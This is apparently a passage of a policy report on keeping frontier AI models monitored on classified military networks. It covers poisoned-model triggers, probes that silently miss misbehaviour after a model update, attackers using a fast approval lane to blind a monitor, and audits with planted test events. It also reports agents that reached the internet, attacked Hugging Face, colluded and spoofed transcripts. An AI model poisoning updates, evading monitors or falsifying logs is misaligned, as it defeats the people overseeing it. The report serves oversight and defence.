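The findings don't settle the government's later argument that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned replacement. A poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something its builder planned. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting this. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker could choose a far rarer phrase.

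The court noted that nothing in the administrative record explained why pre-deployment testing wouldn't be enough to find hidden biases. The government had relied on Anthropic's description of that testing in its legal argument. The court also observed that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. It was deciding whether Anthropic posed a special risk, and found no evidence that Anthropic did. It did not find that the tests would catch a poisoned model from any company, and they probably wouldn't catch a carefully made one. This is another reason to buy the monitor from a different supplier, since one company's poisoned update then couldn't affect both the model and the monitor.

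Replacing the whole model also means that the agency has to test everything again after even a small correction. If Anthropic retrains Claude to stop using passwords it finds, the new model may also write worse summaries or refuse more questions about radar. A separate classifier can be updated without changing the model.

### OpenAI's claim to update classifiers

OpenAI says its classified deployment will let it run and update classifiers, and that its safety and alignment researchers will "help improve systems over time". These claims are technically compatible with the findings about Claude, since updating a classifier doesn't require access to the model's weights.

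OpenAI does not appear to have published how updates get into the network. Its staff could train the classifier outside, without examples of classified work, and send it in through the cloud provider. Cleared staff could instead retrain it inside the network on real prompts. It would probably then fit the work better, but it would probably have to stay on the classified network.

It is also not public who approves each update, whether the Pentagon tests it first, or how long this takes. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, which could mean that it decides what the classifiers detect and the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new one. The Pentagon is unlikely to have agreed to more than that, because a bad update to a classifier that can block requests could interrupt an operation just as a poisoned model could, and the Pentagon told a court that it feared poisoned updates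 from Anthropic.

### Why a monitor may not fit the next model

A monitor is far smaller than the model it monitors. A probe might take up 1 MB, and a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters would take up about 16 GB, which the diode could carry in two minutes. Monitor updates are also more urgent. When people discover a new way to get harmful requests past a monitor, they can keep using it until the monitor is updated. Analysts can usually wait for an improved model, unless it corrects a serious fault.

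The monitor also depends on the model version. A probe's weights fit the activations of one version, and the same activations may represent something else in the next. In an invented example, a probe has only two weights, 2 and −1, and an agent is about to use a password it found.

| | First activation | Second activation | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
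| New model | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2 × 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.0 | 0.27 |

With an alert threshold of 0.8, the old probe would flag the agent on the old model but miss the same behaviour on the new one. Nothing would crash, and the log would fill with scores that looked normal. A new model with a different number of activations would be safer in this respect, because the old probe would fail to run and someone would notice.

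A language-model monitor is more likely to keep working after the change because it reads text. But its instructions may refer to tools by names that the new model doesn't use, or it may rely on reasoning text that the new model no longer writes. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because its reasoning was short.

The Pentagon plans to use several suppliers, which increases the number of model and monitor pairs to test. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". An enclave with three models and two monitors has six pairs to test, and a change to either monitor means testing it on all three models.

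### Pairing, holding and the fast lane

**Shipping a tested pair.** The developer can build a probe for each new model and deliver the two together under one signed manifest. This prevents the mismatch in the table, as long as the provider also switches and rolls back the two together. But the developer tests the pair on unclassified material, so the agency still has to set thresholds for its own work. The developer also can't include a monitor whose instructions the agency wrote and keeps secret. If the pair can only change as a unit, an urgent fix to the monitor has to wait for the next model.

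**Holding the model until its monitor is ready.** An agency that uses another company's monitor may have to wait, since that company might not see the new model before its release. If the monitor takes 10 days longer than the model, analysts spend about seven more working days on the old version, or 1.4 million requests on the enclave. The delay matters little if the new model only writes better summaries, but if it corrects the password fault, the fault remains until the monitor is ready. In that case, the agency could install the new model early but limit its agents to the tools that a simpler monitor, which reads only actions, can cover.

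**A fast approval lane for monitors.** The agency can approve monitor updates separately, under conditions agreed in advance. It should limit this lane to monitors that only read and score. These monitors can't delete a file or stop an operation, so the main dangers are that they miss cases or send reviewers too many alerts. The enclave could run the old and new monitors together for the first week and alert when either one flags something. This would keep a bad update from hiding cases that the old monitor still catches, but it requires enough hardware to run both.

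Three days is probably enough for such an update. On the first day, transfer staff check the signature and bring the monitor in. On the second, the team runs it on last week's million requests and on planted test events, and compares its alerts with the old monitor's. On the third, two people approve it. They should be from different offices because an attacker who wanted to blind the monitor would also use this faster process.

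These choices work well together. The hypothetical enclave could refuse any model that arrives without a monitor tested on it, then update the monitors on their own schedule.

### How old the installed monitor is

Suppose a developer releases a new monitor every 14 days and the agency takes 30 days to install each one. A monitor is 30 days old when it goes live. The next one replaces it 14 days later, when it is 44 days old. Its average age in use is therefore 37 days:

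average age = time to install + half the time between releases

A three-day lane reduces the range to between 3 and 17 days and the average to 10.

| Time between releases | Time to install | Age when installed | Age when replaced | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 30 days | 30 days | 44 days | 37 days |
| 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | 37 days | 33.5 days |
| 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 17 days | 10 days |

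Asking the developer for weekly releases would help little unless the agency also installed them faster. The 37-day figure is optimistic for a small team. With a release every 14 days and 30 days of work on each, two or three updates are in progress at any time. A team that can handle only one at a time would skip some releases and install a new monitor every 30 days, so its monitor would be a little over 50 days old on average.

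The enclave stays exposed to a new trick for the same average times. If the developer learns of the trick on a random day and includes a correction in its next release, the enclave is protected after 37 days on average, or 10 with the fast lane. At two real cases per working day, about 50 would occur in 37 days and 14 in 10 days. If the trick worked in one case out of ten, the monitor would miss five cases because of it during the longer wait and one or two during the shorter. These numbers are small, but people who know a trick tend to use it more often, and one of the missed cases could be a serious leak.

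### Which changes need fresh approval

An authorization to operate covers a system with the connections and protections that the authorizing official reviewed, and it usually expires after a few years. If the system changes before then, the official has to decide whether the original evidence still applies. SP 800-37, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to this process, defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new or upgraded application and changes to security controls.

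A security officer applying this test could easily overlook a new model, because the servers and connections would be the same and one very large data file would have a new name. Yet the new model might use tools in ways the old one never did. No public rule appears to settle whether replacing the weights is a significant change, but it should count as one for a model that runs agents.

A monitor plausibly counts as a security control, so under a strict reading of the rules, a 1 MB monitor update could need the same lengthy review as a new model.

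Continuous authorization offers a way around this. The official approves the team's process for making changes, and updates within agreed limits go live without a new decision. In a 2022 memo, the Pentagon required such teams to monitor their security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and use an approved method for building software. The approach suits ordinary software, where an automatic test usually gives a clear pass or fail. Tests of a model or a monitor give rates, so the official has to decide beforehand which rates are acceptable. For example, the enclave's monitor might have to catch at least 88 of 100 planted events and raise no more than 300 alerts a day on the old log.

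A workable set of rules for the enclave might look like this:

| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| Monitor threshold, within a range set in advance | Monitoring team, with a notice to the authorizing official |
| New version of a monitor that only scores | Fast lane |
| New version of a monitor that can block requests | Deputy, after tests of what it would have blocked |
| System prompt for an agent | Deputy, after the agent repeats its standard tests |
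| New version of the same model | Authorizing official, after full tests with its monitor |
| New tool for agents, such as file deletion | Authorizing official |
| Model from a new supplier | Fresh authorization |

The row on system prompts is strict because a single instruction was enough to trigger the password fault in the warehouse test.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which also ordered the "any lawful use" clauses, sets a target for fielding new models. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported it as a mandate to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a slightly looser directive to arrange deliveries with vendors so that deployment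 within 30 days is possible. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth made this a "primary procurement criterion". The memo therefore seems to tell officials to favour suppliers who can meet the target. It is less clear that installing a model on day 40 would break a rule. The quoted wording makes no exception for classified networks.

Forecast International contrasts the target with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on its air-gapped Top Secret cloud. The 18 months probably include work done before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, because the service went live about 14 months after that release. The target is less than a tenth of either period.

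Updates should arrive quickly because a newer model may correct faults as well as add abilities, and staff who find their official tools poor may take their work elsewhere. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The complaint was about features missing from the unclassified GenAI.mil service, such as the ability to build agents, so a newer model alone might not have helped much.

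But 30 calendar days contain only about 20 working days. On the enclave, transfer and scanning might take two days, staging two, testing eight, adjusting the monitor five, and approval two. That leaves about one day for problems. If the model fails a test and the developer has to retrain it, the agency will miss the target, and the official who decides whether the failure matters will know that. People have also had the least time to find faults in the newest model.

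The agency could gain time by starting its tests before public release, when the 30 days begin. A developer could deliver a near-final version a few weeks early, and the agency could test it while the developer finished its own checks. If the developer then changed the weights, the fingerprints wouldn't match, and the agency would know it had tested a different model.

Agencies could also share test results. Hegseth's memo calls for "rapid [authority to operate] reciprocity", under which one part of the department accepts another's security evidence instead of producing its own. This makes sense for the signature check, the malware scan and general tests of a model's behaviour, but not for monitor thresholds, which depend on each unit's work.

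The memo also calls for monthly reports to Michael's office on how fast the strategy's leading projects deploy AI, according to Holland & Knight. Those reports could include the age of each installed monitor and whether anyone has tested it on the current model. Without that information, a project that installed a new model on day 29 with a monitor built for the old one would appear to be doing well.

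## Checking from outside that the monitoring works

A project office that reports how old its own monitors are can easily miss a server that nobody updated. To find such mistakes, someone outside the chain of command has to inspect the servers and the log. Several U.S. bodies have some right to do this on a classified network, but those with the strongest rights employ few people who could test a language model.

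### Who is allowed to look

Inspectors general have the broadest access. They are legally entitled to their agency's records, and they can subpoena documents from contractors, including the instructions a contractor wrote for an agent. The Director of National Intelligence can block an audit by the intelligence community's inspector general, much as the defence secretary can at the Pentagon, but must tell Congress. Inspectors general are weaker on technical skill. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* examined how the office that leads the Pentagon's AI policy governs and buys AI, but testing whether a monitor catches an agent using a password it found takes different skills.

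The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. It has a statutory right to agency records and can sue for most of them, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A 2011 intelligence directive also lets agencies withhold information about core collection and analysis. GAO could therefore probably audit a model that plans Army logistics but might be unable to audit one at the NSA. It may also be able to examine developers' records. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must generally allow this, and the four that the Pentagon signed with developers in mid-2025 are worth up to $200 million each. Congress intended that right for checking spending, so a company might resist a request for risk scores.

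Agencies have to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Members don't need a clearance, but their staff do. For a few of the most secret Pentagon programmes, only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee get a briefing. Committees can withhold money, which an inspector general can't do, but they have few engineers and mostly depend on what officials tell them. In September 2026 three Democratic senators complained in a letter that agencies had put AI adoption ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before agencies award contracts, but Congress would have to hire or borrow people who can do that.

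Courts consider a classified system only when somebody sues over it. If an analyst improperly uses a model to look someone up, that person will rarely know, and so will rarely be able to show the harm that a lawsuit requires. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. Anthropic's suit got further because the company knew exactly what the Pentagon had done to it. Even then, the California court relied on declarations, not an inspection of Claude Gov.

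Engineers with clearances have the skill to do these checks but no general right of access. They work at the national laboratories, at nonprofit research centres that serve the military, and at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. The Pentagon's operational test office has a legal right to the department's test data, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. The work is hard even for people with access. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI* reports that 37% of Defense Department IT leaders in a trade-press survey named difficulty validating models in classified environments as a technical obstacle.

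Some other countries give a standing body both access and technical staff. The Dutch committee that reviews the intelligence services can search their systems directly. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies' use of surveillance powers and has a panel of technical advisers. Either arrangement could probably cover a model's logs, at least where the model handles intercepted data, but neither body would have an obvious role in a military headquarters that uses a model for planning. For that use, the public has the department's own account, such as the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises its work on responsible AI.

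### What the rules require

The nearest thing to a general American rule was a framework for AI in national security systems that the Biden White House issued in October 2024. It banned some uses and, for others it called high-impact, required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. An agency could waive these requirements.

The framework's status is now unclear. In a 2025 review of federal AI requirements, GAO noted that President Trump had rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for the framework. He also ordered a review of his predecessor's national security memoranda. Rescinding the order didn't by itself withdraw the framework, which accompanied a separate memorandum, but an agency would be unwise to rely on it as the reason for monitoring a model. The civilian rules that followed in 2025 require ongoing monitoring of high-impact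 AI, but they exclude national security systems.

Congress has supplied a partial replacement. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that includes standards for auditing and monitoring. It also requires a cross-functional team to develop a common way of assessing models. Because these requirements are in a statute, they are harder to drop than a White House framework. But the act leaves the details to the department, which could comply with a policy that covers monitoring for intruders but not for misuse by authorized staff.

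Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported in April 2026 that Congress was far from passing broader safeguards, and that advocates hoped to use the next annual defence bill to pass them.

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six "Responsible AI" tenets that encourage real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's latest review of the subject, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a memo shows what the department wants but lacks the standing of a formal instruction. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's directives, which stress speed. The old requirement to review audit records weekly still applies to national security systems, but staff can meet it without looking at what a model did.

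### GAO's ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the review that Czyz directed, is the best public evidence of whether Pentagon projects plan to monitor their AI. Senators asked for the review in a report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, and GAO published it on 14 October 2026.

GAO sent a survey to ten parts of the department, including the military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks, and four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets.

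An official who answered "don't know" hasn't ruled out monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and an official may not know about monitoring that a colleague has planned. The answer is still worrying, because monitoring is easiest to arrange while engineers are designing the system. The seven who said yes were describing an intention, and nothing in the published results suggests that GAO tested a monitor.

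These ten projects included automatic target recognition and other tools that have little in common with a chatbot, and most of the Pentagon's classified agreements with model developers came after the survey. The projects therefore aren't a sample of frontier models on classified networks. GAO warned that the results can't be generalised even to the Pentagon's other AI projects, of which officials had counted 378 by February 2026. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't knows" would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

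The Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In August 2025 the department had moved the division's parent office under its research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, who also leads much of the push to deploy AI faster. A council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

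Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings, cites two survey answers that bear directly on classified networks. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The Pentagon agreed to address the division's staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October. GAO can only make recommendations, and according to Bot Mutiny, GAO's earlier ones on the department's AI workforce and collaboration were still open in May 2026.

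### An audit of the hypothetical enclave

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for auditing an AI monitor on a classified network. The procedure below needs few technical staff, and most of its steps don't require access to real prompts. An inspector general's office could run it on the enclave of 20,000 users in about six weeks.

The auditor starts by checking that the log is complete. Suppose the gateway counted 200,000 requests one day and the log holds 199,400 records for that day, so 600 records, or 0.3%, are missing. If records went missing at random at that rate all year, the log would lack only one or two of the roughly 500 requests a year that are worth investigating. But if all 600 missing records came from one application between 10 and 11 p.m., someone may have switched off its logging for an hour.

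The auditor should match individual request numbers as well as compare totals, because duplicate records can hide missing ones. If 500 of the 199,400 records are duplicates, 1,100 of the 200,000 requests the gateway counted have no record. A contractor could also have connected an application directly to the model, and the gateway would not have counted its requests. The servers that run the model keep a third count. If they processed 201,000 requests, then 1,000 bypassed the gateway and probably the monitor too.

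The next step is to find out what the monitor misses. The auditor plants harmless events, such as a test agent that uses a fake password to open a folder of invented files, and counts how many reach a reviewer. If the monitor missed a share p of such events, the chance that it would catch all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

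(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the monitor catches all 300 events, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of events of that kind.

| Test events | Missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 30 | 13% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |

The last row matters if the auditor wants to split the same 300 events among six kinds of misbehaviour. Each kind then gets only 50 events, and a perfect score on 50 proves much less than a perfect score on 300. Testing only with fake passwords, however many, would not show whether the monitor detects improper surveillance.

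A perfect score should also make the auditor suspicious. The monitor in the earlier calculations detects 90% of real cases, so we would expect it to miss about 30 of the 300 test events. If it misses none, the events may have been too easy, or somebody may have shared the list. The auditor should keep the list sealed from everyone except one senior person in the security operations centre, who can call off a real emergency response to a test event. Ten events a day for 30 working days would add at most 100 minutes to the reviewers' daily work.

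To measure the time to human review, the auditor compares the time of each alert with the time a person first opened it and the time that person made a decision. Suppose reviewers opened 190 alerts after 12 minutes each but left 10 over a weekend for 50 hours. The average wait is about 2 hours 40 minutes, which matches none of the actual waits, and the median is 12 minutes, the same as if the weekend delay had never happened. The auditor should therefore also ask for the ten slowest alerts and find out why they waited.

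To check the age of the installed monitor, the auditor reads its fingerprint on every server and matches it to the developer's list of releases. With the three-day approval process, the monitor should be between 3 and 17 days old. The auditor also checks that somebody tested the monitor with the model now in use.

Finally, the auditor follows one update and one alert from start to finish. Picking the update from the developer's list is best, because the agency's list would leave out any release that the agency never installed. Suppose the developer released a monitor on the 1st, transfer staff brought it in on the 3rd and two people approved it on the 4th. The paperwork has no errors, but one of the four servers kept running the old version for another ten working days and scored 500,000 requests in that time.

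To trace an alert, the auditor picks a high score from the monitor's own records, since the case files contain only alerts that someone acted on. Suppose the monitor scored a run at 10.43 p.m., and a reviewer opened the alert at 10.52 and closed it at 10.53 as a leaked password. Suppose also that the password stayed active and nobody told the authorizing official's deputy. The response would count as a success in the measurements of speed, and the auditor would learn only from the trace that the alert achieved nothing.

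### What METR needed at OpenAI

An audit can show that records exist, but only an investigation shows whether an outsider could use them to work out what an agent did. The closest public test of this came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The three published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

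The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. They established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To establish this, they needed the content of the messages and a way to connect each message to an agent, which no summary of alerts would have provided.

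The investigators also needed software to read the messages. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, and three people working eight-hour days for six days have a total of 144 hours. The investigators used AI models similar to the ones under investigation, and the rogue agents' explanations often swayed those models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An enclave's investigators would have the same problem and might have no second model on the network to try.

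Some transcripts may also have been unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a blog summary, reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If that is right, even a complete set of transcripts needs checking against records that the agents couldn't write, such as the tools' own logs.

OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, including its one-week scope. The scope mattered because much of the answer to what was arguably an outsider's most important question, whether monitoring led to action, lay outside the agreed dates. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that an internal OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the open internet by 26 May, six weeks before the period METR studied. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its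 own report covered the earlier weeks but was less detailed than METR's. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were right that the company under investigation shouldn't choose the dates, but calling the investigation's limits "terrifying" seems too strong for a project that produced a 91-page account in a few weeks.

METR has asked for more access in future investigations, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With this access, investigators can change one condition at a time to see whether the behaviour returns, and search the training data for what caused it.

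| What investigators need | At OpenAI | In a classified enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages and actions | OpenAI had kept them | Only what the agency chose to log, split among compartments |
| AI tools to read the records | Models similar to those involved | Only models already on the network |
| The model itself, to rerun the event | Held by OpenAI | Held by the agency or its host, if nobody has deleted that version |
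| Training data | Held by OpenAI | Held by the developer, outside the network |
| Permission to publish | METR listed the redactions that affected its conclusions | A release review, which may block the details |

OpenAI built and ran the agents, so one company could have given the investigators access to everything. In an enclave, the agency holds the prompts, the contractor holds the instructions and tool settings, and the developer holds the training data. A cleared investigator might need agreements with all three, and the developer's staff might not be allowed to know why the investigator was asking. Much of this would be very difficult to negotiate in the week after an incident, but an agency can settle it in its contracts beforehand.

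METR told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Investigators in an enclave could usefully make the same statement in a short unclassified notice, even if the rest of their report stayed secret. If they couldn't honestly make it, readers could infer from its absence that something important may have been removed.

### Whether to admit independent evaluators

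The case for independent evaluators with clearances is mostly practical. Inspectors general have access and independence but lack the skill, while the developer's engineers have the skill but would be judging their own product. A small team of outside engineers working under an inspector general's authority would have all three. Such a team could also help the Pentagon, which says it respects its limits on surveillance but currently has no way to show this to anyone who doubts it.

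These audits need not take many people. If an audit like the one above takes two evaluators ten working days each, spread over six weeks, then auditing one enclave four times a year takes 80 person-days. Ten enclaves would take 800, or about four full-time staff. That is a small team by Pentagon standards, although the division responsible for Responsible AI across the whole department had only three people.

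Secrecy is the most serious objection to outside checks, because each additional person who reads an AI log is someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Evaluators also change jobs, and one who has studied a Secret network's monitor may later work for a company that sells models to other governments.

Much of the audit avoids this problem because it uses counts, fingerprints and made-up planted events. An evaluator can find 600 missing records without reading any prompts. But someone has to read the cases to judge whether reviewers closed alerts correctly. A cleared reader inside the compartment could check 50 of them on the agency's own terminals and take away only a score. The results from the planted events would still need protection, because a spy could use them to learn which misbehaviour the monitor misses.

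The other main objection is that outside evaluation could interfere with command. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", and he rejected any vendor veto over operations. Commanders may see an outside evaluator as another veto, or worry that officers will hesitate if a civilian might later question each use of the model.

An evaluator who arrives afterwards and has no power to stop anything can't interrupt an operation. During a crisis, the commander could postpone a visit by sending the inspector general a written reason and an end date. The evaluator should also examine the monitoring and leave the wisdom of military decisions to others, though the two can't always be separated. If an alert concerns a request to rank targets, asking whether the reviewer handled it properly is close to asking whether the officer should have made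 the request. Findings also create pressure, because a committee that learns of 10,000 unread alerts may withhold money, but officers already face that kind of pressure from audits of fuel and ammunition.

The United States already allows outside engineers into equally secret work. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose cleared experts inspect the sites that build and maintain nuclear weapons. The board recommends changes to the energy secretary but can't order them. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access, and Congress had to strengthen that access in law. Evaluators who depend on an agency's invitation would have even less protection, and might soften their findings to be invited back. A statute could give them fixed terms, a right of entry and the right to report directly to the committees. Without a statute, the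 inspector general should at least choose the evaluators and the dates.
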